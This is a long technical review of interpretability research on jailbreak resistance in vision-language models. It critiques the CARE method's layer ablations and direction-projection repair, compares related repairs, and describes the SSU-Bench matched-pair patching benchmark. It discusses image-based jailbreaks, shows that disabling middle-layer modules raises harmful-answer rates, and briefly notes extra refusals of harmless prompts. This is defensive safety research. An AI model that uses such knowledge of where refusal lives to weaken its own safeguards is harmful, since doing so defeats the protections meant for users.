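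The plot doesn't give the number of prompts, but 144 is a reasonable guess from other results in the supplement. For the same category, the repaired Qwen model resisted 97.2%, 92.4%, 88.9% and 83.3% of attacks in the four forms, and all four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 144. With 144 prompts, the rise from 33% to 59% is about 37 extra harmful answers, far more than chance would explain. The rise from 33% to 40% is only about 10 answers. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so chance could easily produce a rise that small. Both runs presumably used the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could be a more sensitive test. Fu and colleagues mark some bars with one or two stars, but the supplement doesn't explain them.

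The two interventions also differ in strength, which makes it hard to rank the modules. Bypassing an FFN removes its entire output. Under uniform attention, the heads still write an average over all the positions they can see. For an input of 600 visual tokens followed by 40 text tokens, 94% of that average at the last position would come from the image. The heads can no longer select among positions, but they still carry information from the image to the text. A fairer comparison would remove the attention term altogether, or match the two interventions by how much they change the residual stream.

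A different method gives some independent reason to think that middle-layer FFNs matter, at least for harmful text, which makes the FFN result more credible. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for single neurons that drive refusal of harmful text. They searched attention outputs as well as parts of the FFN, and the neurons they confirmed were concentrated in the middle-layer FFNs.

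In the bottom row of the table, blocking the key layers raised the attack success rate by 22 points for requests with no image, compared with 19 to 33 points for the forms with an image. The layers therefore seem to be involved in processing harmful requests in general, and can't be a special route by which images get past the model's safety training. Such a general role would make sense if the VLM inherited much of its refusal behaviour from its language model.

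### Separation between harmful and benign samples

In another part of the diagnosis, Fu and colleagues changed nothing inside the model. They recorded hidden states for 500 harmful and 500 benign samples and used three measures to calculate how well the two groups separate at each layer.

The silhouette score compares a sample's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

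s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the sample is much closer to its own group than to the other, and a score of 0 means it is equally far from both. In Qwen, the average score peaked at 0.357 in layer 13. A sample with that score is about 36% closer to its own group than to the other, so the groups are distinct but loose.

The class separation ratio compares the distance between the groups with the spread within them. It peaked at 1.383, also in layer 13. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far apart the centres of the groups are, giving more weight to directions in which samples vary little. It peaked at 51.8 in layer 12.

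Calculating the Mahalanobis distance requires inverting a matrix that describes how the numbers in a hidden state vary together. With 3,584 numbers per hidden state, 1,000 samples are too few for that matrix to have an inverse. Researchers can reduce the number of dimensions or adjust the matrix, but the resulting distance depends on how they do it. The curves for Qwen cover only layers 7 to 20 of 28, so the peaks are the highest values in that range and not necessarily in the whole model.

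Even a perfect measurement of this kind would show only an association, with the same limits as a probe. In the toy network, channel A and the unused channel B would both get a silhouette score of exactly 1. Yet in the supplement, Fu and colleagues present these measures under the heading "Causal mediation analysis in Qwen" and introduce them as the analysis itself.

Fu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of module by measuring how strongly each one's activations correlate across samples. Attention activations were strongly correlated, which they label "high entanglement", and FFN activations were less so. This, too, is an association. If a module writes nearly the same large vector for every input, its outputs will be highly correlated even when a small remaining component distinguishes harmful requests perfectly and the rest of the network relies on it.

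The best reason to include the clustering is that it agrees with the blocking. In Qwen, the groups separate best at layers 12 and 13, and blocking damages safety most at layers 12 to 14. This agreement is encouraging, but the two methods measure different things. The hidden state after layer 13 contains what every layer up to that point has added, so the good separation there could come mostly from earlier layers. Blocking layers 12 to 14 removes only what those three layers add.

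### Layers that help the model refuse

Blocking the key layers raised the attack success rate, so on balance they must have been helping the model give safe answers, and it is wrong to call them unsafe channels.

In places, Fu and colleagues also say that blocking reduces the attack success rate, although the rates they report went up. Elsewhere they call the same parts "safety-critical", which fits the results much better. Li, Zhang and colleagues found neurons whose ablation makes a model refuse less, and they call them "safety neurons". The effect is in the same direction as in CARE, but the label is nearly the opposite.

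The name may be defensible, because a part that normally supports refusal could also be where attacks take effect, which would make it a channel for unsafe behaviour. *HARC* proposes such a mechanism, in which some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the signal for harm is present. But blocking a layer can't test this idea, because it shows only what happens without the layer's contribution. A better test would take a successful attack, copy in the state of layers 12 to 14 from a run in which the model refused the same request, and check whether the refusal returns. If it did, the attack must have worked at least partly by changing the state at that depth.

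The attack success rate also doesn't show changes that cancel out. Suppose that, of 144 requests, 48 get a harmful answer before the block and 85 after it. The increase could mean that 37 safe answers became harmful and nothing else changed, or that 57 became harmful while 20 harmful ones became safe. In the second case, the layers would support refusal for some requests and help produce harm for others, but only the first role would show in the total.

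Counting the changes in each direction solves this problem. Li and Harris did this when they skipped or restored single layers in their text-only model, and they counted a change only when two automatic judges agreed on it. Skipping a later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer, while another 170 refusals did not change. Restoring a missing layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal.

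*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) uses a simpler method in its tests on VLMs. It ablates attention heads and measures the effect only on prompts that the model refused at first, so any change must be a loss of refusal. This design doesn't test for parts that produce harm, but it makes claims about refusal much easier to interpret.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

If the key layers do support refusal, they could do so by detecting that a request is harmful or by turning that detection into a refusal. Zhao and colleagues showed that these two processes are separable in text-only models. Blocking either process would raise the attack success rate.

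Li and Harris give an example of the second kind. In their text-only model, a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still got a harmful answer even though the probe classified them as harmful at layer 20. One prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster. The probe identified it as harmful at layer 16 and the model refused it, but when the researchers skipped layer 21, the model wrote the report. Skipping layer 21 couldn't have erased what the probe had read five layers earlier, so the model still had the information but didn't use it to refuse.

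They also copied a state in the other direction. They gave the model a harmless request for a tutorial on finding and repairing security flaws, and replaced its layer-16 state at the last input token with the state from a request about exploiting such flaws. The model first said that it couldn't provide tutorials, then discussed how to repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same size didn't produce the refusal-like opening. This is a single case, but it suggests that a state can push a model towards refusing without changing how it interprets the task.

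The depth of CARE's layers doesn't show whether switching them off disrupted the processing of harmfulness or of refusal. *HARC* compares the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, another text-only model. They are most similar around layer 12 and differ most in late layers, from about 20 to 28. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B is organised similarly, switching off a block in the middle of the network would probably disrupt both.

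Researchers could test whether blocking layers 12 to 14 removes a model's ability to recognize harm or only the link between recognition and refusal. With those layers blocked, they would repeat Zhao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, which asks the model whether each request could cause harm. If the model still answers "yes" but no longer refuses, it has lost the link. If it answers "no", it may have lost the recognition itself.

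### The missing mediated effect

Fu and colleagues call the diagnosis causal mediation analysis, but Pearl's indirect effect requires two inputs, x and x′. CARE has only the harmful request x, and compares the model with and without a block:

effect of the block = E[Y(x, blocked)] − E[Y(x)]

Here Y is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. This difference is a valid causal effect, and for the generated images in the table it equals 0.59 − 0.33 = 0.26. But it isn't the part of an input's effect that passes through the layers.

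The distinction matters because a layer does many things at once. Layers 12 to 14 may respond to the harm in a request, but they probably also help the model follow the grammar and interpret the image. Blocking the layers removes all of these functions. A mediation analysis would keep most of them, because it would replace the layers' state with the state from a closely matched harmless request. The two states would differ mainly in how the layers respond to harm, so if refusals disappeared after the swap, that would be much more specific evidence that refusals depend on this response.

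Li, Zhang and colleagues came close to this for individual neurons. They replaced each candidate neuron's value with its average over a set of harmless requests, which approximates the value it would have had if the input had looked safe. This is much closer to Pearl's formula than blocking the neuron, though an average isn't the same as a matched counterpart.

One could also measure how much of an image's effect passes through the key layers by comparing a harmful request in plain text with the same request moved into a picture. For Qwen in the physical-harm category, however, the image has little effect. Without any block, the attack success rate is 31% for plain text and between 32% and 39% for the forms with an image. Perturbed images that attackers optimise to break the model would suit this test better because their effect is much larger.

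Fu and colleagues use "causal discovery" only in its loose sense. They also promise in their abstract to locate neurons, but they ablate nothing smaller than a whole module. By comparison, Li, Zhang and colleagues started from about a million candidate neurons per model and confirmed 105 that support the refusal of harmful text in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Knowing that the FFNs of three layers matter narrows the search considerably, but it doesn't identify any of those neurons.

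### Controls for general damage

The weights and the requests stayed the same during the ablations, so the blocks caused the extra harmful answers. In the tested models, safe answers to these requests depend on computation in the middle layers, and much more on some layers than on others. Other parts of the model must contribute too, since 41% of the answers to the generated images were still not harmful after the block.

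It is still unclear whether the layers matter for safety in particular or for everything the model does. If the model needs a layer to understand requests in general, it also needs that layer to understand harmful ones. Blocking the layer could then make the model miss the danger in one picture for the same reason it would miscount the chairs in another.

Fu and colleagues score answers with a classifier that looks for harmful content, and nonsense should score low. The rise in the rate of answers flagged as harmful therefore suggests that the blocked models could still write fairly coherent text. It doesn't show that their understanding was intact, and the classifier could misjudge the strange answers of a damaged model.

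Extra measurements would separate the possible roles of the blocked layers:

| Role of the blocked layers | Attack success rate | Model's view of whether the request is harmful | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing harmful content | falls | unchanged | roughly unchanged |
| Carrying the refusal | rises | unchanged | roughly unchanged |
| Recognising harm | rises | often wrong | roughly unchanged |
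| General processing | may rise or fall | often wrong | falls |

CARE reports only the attack success rate for its ablations. Fu and colleagues tested ordinary abilities, using benchmarks such as MM-Bench and MM-Vet, only on the repaired models. Running the same benchmarks on the blocked models would have directly checked for general damage.

Li, Zhang and colleagues ablated the 105 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The refusal rate fell by 21 points on harmful requests similar to those used to find the neurons, and by 16.5 points on requests from another dataset. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 7.4%. Because the ablation did fairly little general damage, the neurons are good candidates for a specific role in refusal.

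In another test, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed 500 directions from layer 12 of the same model, one of CARE's key layers. Refusals fell by 27 points, but perplexity rose by 1,083%. Removing 500 random directions also lowered refusals, by 12 points. They attribute the larger drop to the model no longer working properly. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a broken model produces few of those. CARE's classifier is less prone to this error, but its ablations include neither a perplexity check nor a random comparison.

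The random comparison is harder to do well with layers than with neurons. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared each candidate neuron with 300 control neurons and confirmed it only if its effect stood out from theirs. But a model with 28 layers has only 26 blocks of three neighbouring layers. Even if researchers chose layers 12 to 14 before seeing the results, that block would have a 1 in 26 chance, or about 4%, of showing the largest effect by luck. Testing smaller units or replicating the result in more models would give stronger evidence.

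A test on harmless requests would also help, because the attack success rate can change simply because the model has become more or less likely to refuse requests in general. Li and Harris saw such a shift when they restored all the skipped layers only while the model read the prompt. Harmful answers fell from 41.7% to 9.6% on one benchmark, but refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 12.0% to 27.6%. When they also restored the layers while the model wrote its answer, harmful answers fell to 7.6% and refusals of harmless requests to 7.2%. The model had become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which would have been hard to see from the rate of harmful answers alone.

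Controls could also help explain a disagreement about location. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* subtracts the attention heads that matter for benign inputs from those that matter for harmful ones, and places the safety-critical heads of VLMs mainly in the lower layers. CARE places its key layers in the middle. Both results can be right, since one concerns attention heads and the other concerns whole layers whose effect comes mostly from FFNs. But CARE doesn't subtract what matters for benign inputs, so its middle layers could stand out partly because they matter for inputs in general. Repeating the layer scan with ordinary questions would show whether switching off those same layers also reduces the model's accuracy most.

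## CARE's repair, and what it shows about the location

CARE's repair acts on the feed-forward modules (FFNs) of the layers that mattered most in the blocking experiments. Fu and colleagues look for directions in the FFN activations that distinguish attacks from ordinary inputs, then remove those directions while the model runs, without changing its weights. The repair sharply lowers the attack success rate, which they take as confirmation that they located the right layers.

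The procedure has five steps:

1. Record FFN activations at the chosen layers for malicious and benign inputs.
2. Score the tokens of each input and keep the top eighth.
3. Find the 256 directions in which the malicious activations vary most, relative to the benign ones.
4. For each new request, remove these directions from the FFN activations and add a benign term in their place.
5. Do this once with directions from visual tokens and once with directions from text tokens, and average the two results.

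CARE changes nothing inside the model until step 4. The earlier steps use recorded activations, so the directions are based on association, as in probing. Causal evidence informs only the choice of layers and the choice of FFNs over attention.

### Scoring the tokens

For an input with 600 visual tokens and 40 text tokens, keeping an eighth leaves 75 visual and 5 text tokens. To choose the visual ones, CARE measures how similar each visual token's vector v(i) is to each text token's vector t(j):

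K(i, j) = exp(−|v(i) − t(j)|² / m)

Here m is the median of all squared distances. This formula, a radial basis function kernel, gives 1 for identical vectors, about 0.37 for vectors at the median distance, and nearly 0 for vectors far apart. CARE then subtracts each visual token's average similarity from its individual similarities, squares the differences and adds them up. Finally, it rescales these sums to scores from 0 to 1.

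Suppose there are only two text tokens. A visual token with similarities of 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0, because neither differs from their average. A visual token with similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and ranks higher, although it is less similar to both text tokens. A visual token therefore scores higher when its similarities are more uneven. Text tokens get their scores in much the same way, from their similarities to one another.

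Fu and colleagues describe the high-scoring visual tokens as those "most responsible for triggering jailbreak behaviors". But they calculate the scores without using the model's answer, which affects only their choice of inputs to analyse. A causal test would blank out the high-scoring tokens and check whether the attack success rate falls more than it does after blanking out random ones. The supplement shows pictures and prompts with the high-scoring tokens highlighted, which is weaker evidence.

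### Directions in which attacks vary more

CARE next computes a covariance matrix for each group, C_b for the benign activations and C_m for the malicious ones. A covariance matrix describes how much the activations vary in every direction. Along a direction u, the variance is uᵀCu. The directions that CARE wants are solutions of a generalised eigenvalue problem:

C_m u = λ C_b u

For each solution, λ is the malicious variance along u divided by the benign variance. A λ of 16 means the malicious activations have 16 times the variance of the benign ones in that direction. CARE keeps the 256 directions with the largest λ, about 7% of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

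Before computing the covariances, Fu and colleagues centre each group on its own mean, which removes any difference between the means. Suppose that along some direction the benign activations are 1 and 3, and the malicious ones are 11 and 13. Any threshold between 3 and 11 separates the groups. After centring, both groups become −1 and 1, so λ is 1, which gives no basis for CARE to select the direction. Harmfulness and refusal directions, like SSU-Bench's verdict direction, are usually computed from the difference between the group means.

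Extra variance may also come from how the researchers assembled the data. Their malicious images come from several collections, including JailbreakV, adversarial samples and FigStep's pictures of text, while their benign images all come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Pooling such different sources adds variance along the directions that distinguish them, and those directions can get a large λ without having anything to do with harm. Consistent with this, the supplement reports that when Fu and colleagues added 500 Flickr photographs to the benign set, the repaired model's score rose from 61.40% to 63.79% on MM-Vet and from 82.24% to 83.50% on MM-Bench. However, their MM-Vet test had only 100 items, so the first gain amounts to about two items.

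The textual directions come from a better contrast, because the researchers sorted the text samples by whether the model's answer was harmful. But short texts supply few vectors, and C_b has no inverse when there are too few, which is the same problem as with the Mahalanobis distance. At five tokens per prompt, CARE would need more than 700 benign prompts, or some adjustment to the matrix that the published equations don't include.

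The directions that detect a concept best can also be noticeably worse for controlling it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that linear probes often capture directions with little causal effect. Restricting the probes to what the paper calls high-capacity subspaces improved median steering performance by 17% to 118% across models, while reducing detection accuracy by only 3%.

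### A projection that can overshoot

CARE places its 256 directions in the columns of a matrix U and edits an activation h as follows:

h′ = Ph + β(I − P)h_benign, where P = I − UUᵀ

The matrix P should delete the part of h that lies along the malicious directions, and the second term replaces it with a benign activation's component along them. This works if the columns of U are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The eigenvalue problem instead scales each column u so that uᵀC_b u = 1, which can make its length very different from 1.

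Take activations with two numbers. Let the benign variances be 1 and 0.25 and the malicious ones 1 and 4, so that C_b = diag(1, 0.25) and C_m = diag(1, 4). The ratios are 1 and 16, and CARE selects the second direction. For uᵀC_b u to equal 1, u must be (0, 2). Then:

UUᵀ = diag(0, 4)

P = I − UUᵀ = diag(1, −3)

An activation of (3, 2) should become (3, 0). It becomes (3, −6) instead, with the malicious component reversed and three times as large.

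The error depends on the units, whereas a true projection gives the same result in any units. If every activation in the example were ten times larger, the benign variance along the second direction would be 25 and u would be (0, 0.2). The matrix would then keep 96% of the component it was meant to delete.

The remedy is to orthonormalise U by replacing its columns with perpendicular ones of length 1 that span the same directions. This takes one line of code, but neither the paper nor the supplement mentions it, so whether the reported results come from a true projection depends on the implementation. The repaired models still answer ordinary questions well, which is some evidence against large reversals in 256 directions. But Fu and colleagues also report a "projection strength" of 4.5 that appears in none of the equations. It might be the value of β. If it multiplies UUᵀ instead, even an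 orthonormal U would reverse the malicious components and make them 3.5 times as large.

The supplement also claims a guarantee that the repair shrinks an activation's squared size, with each direction weighted by its malicious variance, to at most (1 − λ_k) times its old value. Here λ_k is the smallest λ among the chosen directions. In the example, λ_k is 16 and the weighted square of (3, 2) is 1 × 9 + 4 × 4 = 25, so the bound would be −15 × 25 = −375, but a sum of squares can't be negative. A true projection lowers the value to 9, while the unnormalised formula raises it to 153.

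The bound cannot hold if any λ_k is above 1, and CARE looks for directions with λ_k above 1 because attacks vary more than benign inputs along them. The bound also fails for smaller positive values. For example, an activation of (3, 0) has no malicious component, so a correct projection leaves it unchanged, but the bound would require it to shrink for every positive λ_k. The repair may still work well in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

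### Combining the two corrections

The visual and textual directions produce two edited versions of the same activation, h′_vis and h′_txt. CARE averages them and gives more weight to whichever moved further from the original:

w = |h′_vis − h| / (|h′_vis − h| + |h′_txt − h|)

h′ = w h′_vis + (1 − w) h′_txt

The main paper prints h_txt instead of h in the numerator, but the proof in the supplement uses h. If the visual correction moves the activation by 3 units and the textual one by 1, then w is 0.75. Averaging partly undoes both removals. In this example, a visual direction that the textual correction leaves untouched keeps a quarter of its original strength, apart from the benign term.

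In their supplement, Fu and colleagues present these weights as minimising the total size of the intervention, which they define as w times the square of the visual change plus (1 − w) times the square of the textual change. As they note in their proof, this expression is linear in w, so its minimum lies at an extreme, with all the weight on the smaller correction. In the example, w = 0.75 gives a total of 7, while w = 0 gives 1. Giving more weight to the larger correction may be a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't produce the minimum claimed in the theorem.

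### Fewer harmful answers, and the price

The reported improvements are large, whatever the problems with the derivation. The table shows the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on JailbreakV, MM-SafetyBench and two benchmarks of perturbed images, PGD-Toxic and PGD-Jailbreak, at one perturbation size.

| Version of Qwen | JailbreakV | MM-SafetyBench | PGD-Toxic | PGD-Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
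| Unrepaired | 20.00% | 36.29% | 61.11% | 73.18% |
| Visual correction only | 14.30% | 17.46% | 15.51% | 27.45% |
| Textual correction only | 10.71% | 26.73% | 46.13% | 30.17% |
| "Random" version | 22.30% | 36.10% | 64.35% | 73.10% |
| Full CARE | 6.55% | 8.72% | 4.60% | 10.68% |

Both corrections contribute, and the visual one accounts for most of the effect against PGD-Toxic. Of the first two benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench gives stronger evidence because it isn't among the sources that Fu and colleagues list for building the directions. They excluded the JailbreakV images they had used to build the directions from the tests, but the remaining images could still share a style with those. CARE did better than earlier methods in most comparisons, but Fu and colleagues overstate this when they say it had the lowest rate on every benchmark. Another method beat it in three of the eight perturbed-image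 tests on Qwen.

The results for LLaVA-OneVision are harder to interpret because the reported figures are inconsistent. The unrepaired model's harmful-answer rate on JailbreakV is 45.71% in the main comparison but 22.03% in the ablation results. The repaired rate is 7.03% in both, so the repair removed either 85% or 68% of the harmful answers. The value 45.71 also appears in the ablation results for a different condition, which suggests a copying error. The repaired model's rate on PGD-Jailbreak also differs, at 8.46% in the main comparison and 15.12% in the ablation results. All versions show a large improvement, but small differences between methods or layers are hard to trust when the two reported baselines differ by a factor of two.

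The repair worsens performance on harmless requests. MM-Vet scores fell by 5.73% for Qwen and 3.16% for LLaVA, though Qwen lost only about 1% on MM-Bench. Fu and colleagues also found that refusals rose from 15.09% to 21.9% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore come from refusing more requests that merely look suspicious. This probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, since the rate on MM-SafetyBench fell by about 28 points while refusals on OR-Bench rose by about 7.

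The "random" version is the closest to a control, and it changed almost nothing. Fu and colleagues don't define it, but it most likely removes random directions at the same layers. That would be useful evidence that the choice of directions matters, but a fair control would also have to change the activations by the same amount as CARE's edit does. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent the language they are writing in, scales its random vectors to the length of the targeted ones for this reason. A random set of 256 directions contains, on average, 7% of an activation's squared length, so the random version was a weaker edit if CARE's directions contain much more.

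In the blocking experiments, switching off the FFNs in the key layers made Qwen less safe, yet CARE's repair, which removes part of their output, made it safer. These FFNs may write some signals that support refusal and others that interfere with it. Blocking would remove both, while CARE might remove mainly the interference. The benign term could also explain the improvement. If h_benign is a fixed average, the term adds the same vector to every activation, which amounts to ordinary steering. Running the repair with β set to 0 would separate the effect of removing directions from that of adding the vector, but the published ablations don't include this test.

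### Nearly the same result at other depths

If the repair works because safety goes wrong in layers 12 to 14, it should work much less well at other layers. Fu and colleagues applied it at different depths and averaged the attack success rate over each region.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.1% (1–9) | 11.5% (10–18) | 13.8% (19–26) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 26.8% (1–12) | 21.7% (16–24) | 23.8% (25–35) |

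The CARE paper concludes that the best layers "precisely coincide" with the ones it had located. The middle region has the lowest average in both models, but in Qwen that average is only 0.6 percentage points below the early layers', or six answers in a test of 1,000 prompts. In LLaVA, it is 5.1 points below the early layers' and 2.1 below the late layers'. The paper gives no margin of error for these averages.

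Regional averages could hide differences between layers. Qwen's middle region spans nine layers, and the blocking experiments singled out three of them, so averaging might dilute a strong effect at those three. Testing each layer separately, on the same prompts and with edits of equal size, would settle this. The averages show that the repair works almost anywhere in Qwen. This makes it very unlikely that the "random" version meant random layers, because a repair at a random depth should have worked too.

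A repair can succeed far from the cause of a failure because all layers share the residual stream. An edit can prevent a problem that would arise in a later layer or override one that arose in an earlier layer. Even a filter that replaces every answer with a refusal brings the attack success rate to zero, but this doesn't show which layer is faulty.

### A repair without a causal search

A repair that does not use a causal search can help show what the search contributes. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) describe one, called CMRM, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They first tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful text requests, each paired with a harmless image. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of the requests with their images, 56.87% with a blank image, and 1.91% with no image. They concluded that the mere presence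 of an image moves the hidden states away from the region where the language model learned to refuse.

CMRM moves the states back. For each request it compares the last token's state without an image, h_text, and with a meaningless image, h_blank, and adds the difference to the state for the real input:

h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

If the real image is blank and α is 1, the right-hand side reduces to h_text. At a single layer, the correction would then be the same as activation patching from a run without the image. The two runs differ only in the image, so they give a much cleaner contrast than CARE's comparison of attacks with everyday photographs.

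Applying the correction at all 32 layers lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%. A version that needs less computation uses one direction for the whole dataset and lowered the rate to 5.41%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of ordinary ability, fell by about two points with either version.

Liu and colleagues varied which layers they corrected, but only to tune the method. Correcting all the layers gave an unsafe rate of 4.32% in this test, while correcting only layers 5 to 24 gave 16.94%. Restricting the repair to the middle layers made it worse, but it also meant fewer edits. Comparing equally wide ranges at different depths would give better evidence about location.

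CMRM's 3.15% can't be compared directly with CARE's results, because the models, attacks and judges all differ. CMRM also needs a language model that refuses well when there is no image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often failed to refuse in the physical-harm category, so restoring its text-only state would not help much there. The supplement to CARE has a closer comparison on the same model. ShiftDC, another method that corrects the shift due to images, reached 10.31% on MM-SafetyBench, against 8.72% for CARE, and 11.17% on JailbreakV, against 6.55%. Fu and colleagues attribute CARE's advantage to its handling of both modalities. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute the advantage to the location of the edit.

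### When location and repair come apart

Researchers who edit facts in language models ran into this problem earlier. Meng and colleagues used their patching method, causal tracing, to choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the tracing results predicted which edits would succeed. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, traced each one, and tried to overwrite it at nine layers.

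The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked. Adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default place to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change. Tracing had little variation to explain partly because the edits succeeded almost everywhere, with average scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the result also held for other editing methods, which left more variation unexplained, and for tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

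In Hase and colleagues' view, causal tracing does show where a model carries a fact, but this is a different question from where an intervention can change the model's output. An edit to one layer may override a fact stored in another. The same could be true of CARE, whose blocking experiments might correctly identify layers that refusal depends on even if those layers are no better to repair than others.

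Later work shows that how well tracing predicts the best layers to edit varies from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in layers where tracing found little effect. Three ways of locating the facts agreed in both models, so poor localisation can't explain the difference.

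A comparison between layers can also mislead if the edit suits some places better than others. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a method that makes a language model more truthful by adding vectors to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because a probe detects truthfulness well there. With the method's standard edit, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. They then trained a near-optimal edit for each set of heads, and the random sets often did just as well as the chosen ones. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that could match the effect of training the whole model, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

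LLaVA's advantage in the middle layers is ambiguous. CARE builds its edit from how activations vary at each layer, and this method may work better in the middle layers. Finding the best possible edit at each layer would test whether the advantage comes from the layers themselves or from how CARE builds its edits.

An edit can support a claim about location when the same edit fails elsewhere. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases where a language model writes a single wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. In five models, they traced the sign to layers near the end of the network. Subtracting one direction there corrected 13 of 14 of Llama-3.3-70B's errors on integration problems, while random directions and edits at control layers had no effect. In Phi-4, the same procedure located the sign just as clearly, but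 the edit corrected almost nothing because about 15 layers wrote the sign redundantly. The success or failure of a repair therefore doesn't settle whether the location is right. CARE's repair of Qwen worked almost as well at the layers that could have served as controls, so it lacks the contrast that made the Llama result convincing.

A causal search may still help a developer make a repair smaller. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) retrained only the layers of a Qwen model that causal tests had identified. This used 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million and did less damage to other abilities than the wider retraining, while coming close to it on the main measure of remaining failures (0.225 against 0.205, lower is better). But the paper's two rules for predicting when such local edits would succeed both failed on new model families. Trying a weak version of the edit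 seems to be a better guide. In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), the response to a small trial intervention was the main predictor of the effects of stronger ones, and knowing where the model stored the information added little.

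## SSU-Bench: tracing a safety verdict with near-identical inputs

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built SSU-Bench (Safe + Safe → Unsafe) by pairing each harmful input with a closely matched safe one, a comparison that CARE's blocking experiments lacked. They used it to trace safety verdicts in three open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and repeated the main tests on five newer or smaller models.

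### One changed word or one changed region

The benchmark has 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs. The two prompts in a text pair share an image and differ in one word. With a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe, but the same question with "beyond" instead of "behind" is unsafe. In an image pair, one prompt goes with two images that differ only inside a marked region. For example, a traffic light turns red or a crack appears in a helmet. Two annotators confirmed the labels of the combinations and made sure that no image or prompt was harmful when taken alone.

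The image editor that produced the unsafe versions also altered some pixels outside the intended region. The researchers therefore pasted only that region into the safe image, so the two images are identical everywhere else. The region covers a median of 2.65% of the image, which corresponds to about 47 of roughly 1,250 visual tokens in Qwen.

Each image pair also has a perception question about the edit, such as "Is the traffic light red?" If a model correctly answers yes but still judges crossing the road to be safe, poor vision can't explain the mistake.

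Earlier benchmarks use less closely matched pairs. In MSSBench, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multimodal Situational Safety*, a question about swinging a baseball bat might come with a picture of a playing field or of the inside of a shop. The safe images in its chat section come from a collection of everyday photographs and the unsafe ones from a web search, so they differ in far more than the hazard. Such pairs are fine for measuring behaviour, but copying visual tokens from one picture to the other would transfer all the other differences too. *SafetyPairs* (2025) comes closer, since it uses generated counterfactual images to isolate the features that matter for safety.

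### Matched inputs and random noise

Meng and colleagues traced facts by adding random noise to a name, so they didn't need matched inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that matched inputs help isolate the parts of a model that process what differs between them. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, but not those that only register that the sentence is in English, because these do the same thing in both runs.

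The choice between noise and near-identical inputs can change the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the fact-tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL with noise and with swapped names. The peak in the feed-forward modules was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it doesn't normally reach, but they don't call the noise results wrong. For VLMs, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, compared noise with image pairs that differ in one concept, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. The pairs showed that middle-layer feed-forward modules matter, while noise identified only the last layers.

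Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues added noise to the visual tokens of the unsafe images in SSU-Bench, three times for each pair. The noise changed the verdict to "safe" at least once in only 28 of the 66 image pairs that the models judge correctly. In those 28 pairs, patching found nearly the same layers as it did with the matched images, so the main benefit of the matched images here was that the researchers could use all 66 pairs.

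### Normalised recovery

The models receive an instruction to act as a safety classifier and answer "Yes" if the combination is safe and "No" if it is unsafe. The researchers don't let them write an answer. They read the scores that the model gives to the two words as its next token:

z = score("Yes") − score("No")

P = σ(z)

P is the model's probability that the combination is safe. A model classifies a pair correctly if P is above 0.5 for the safe input and below 0.5 for the unsafe one.

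The researchers patch states from the safe run into the unsafe one. Measured in P, normalised recovery (the indirect effect divided by the total effect) is:

R = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

Suppose P is 0.90 for the safe input and 0.10 for the unsafe one, and a patch raises the unsafe input's P to 0.70. Then R = (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75, so the patch restores three quarters of the difference.

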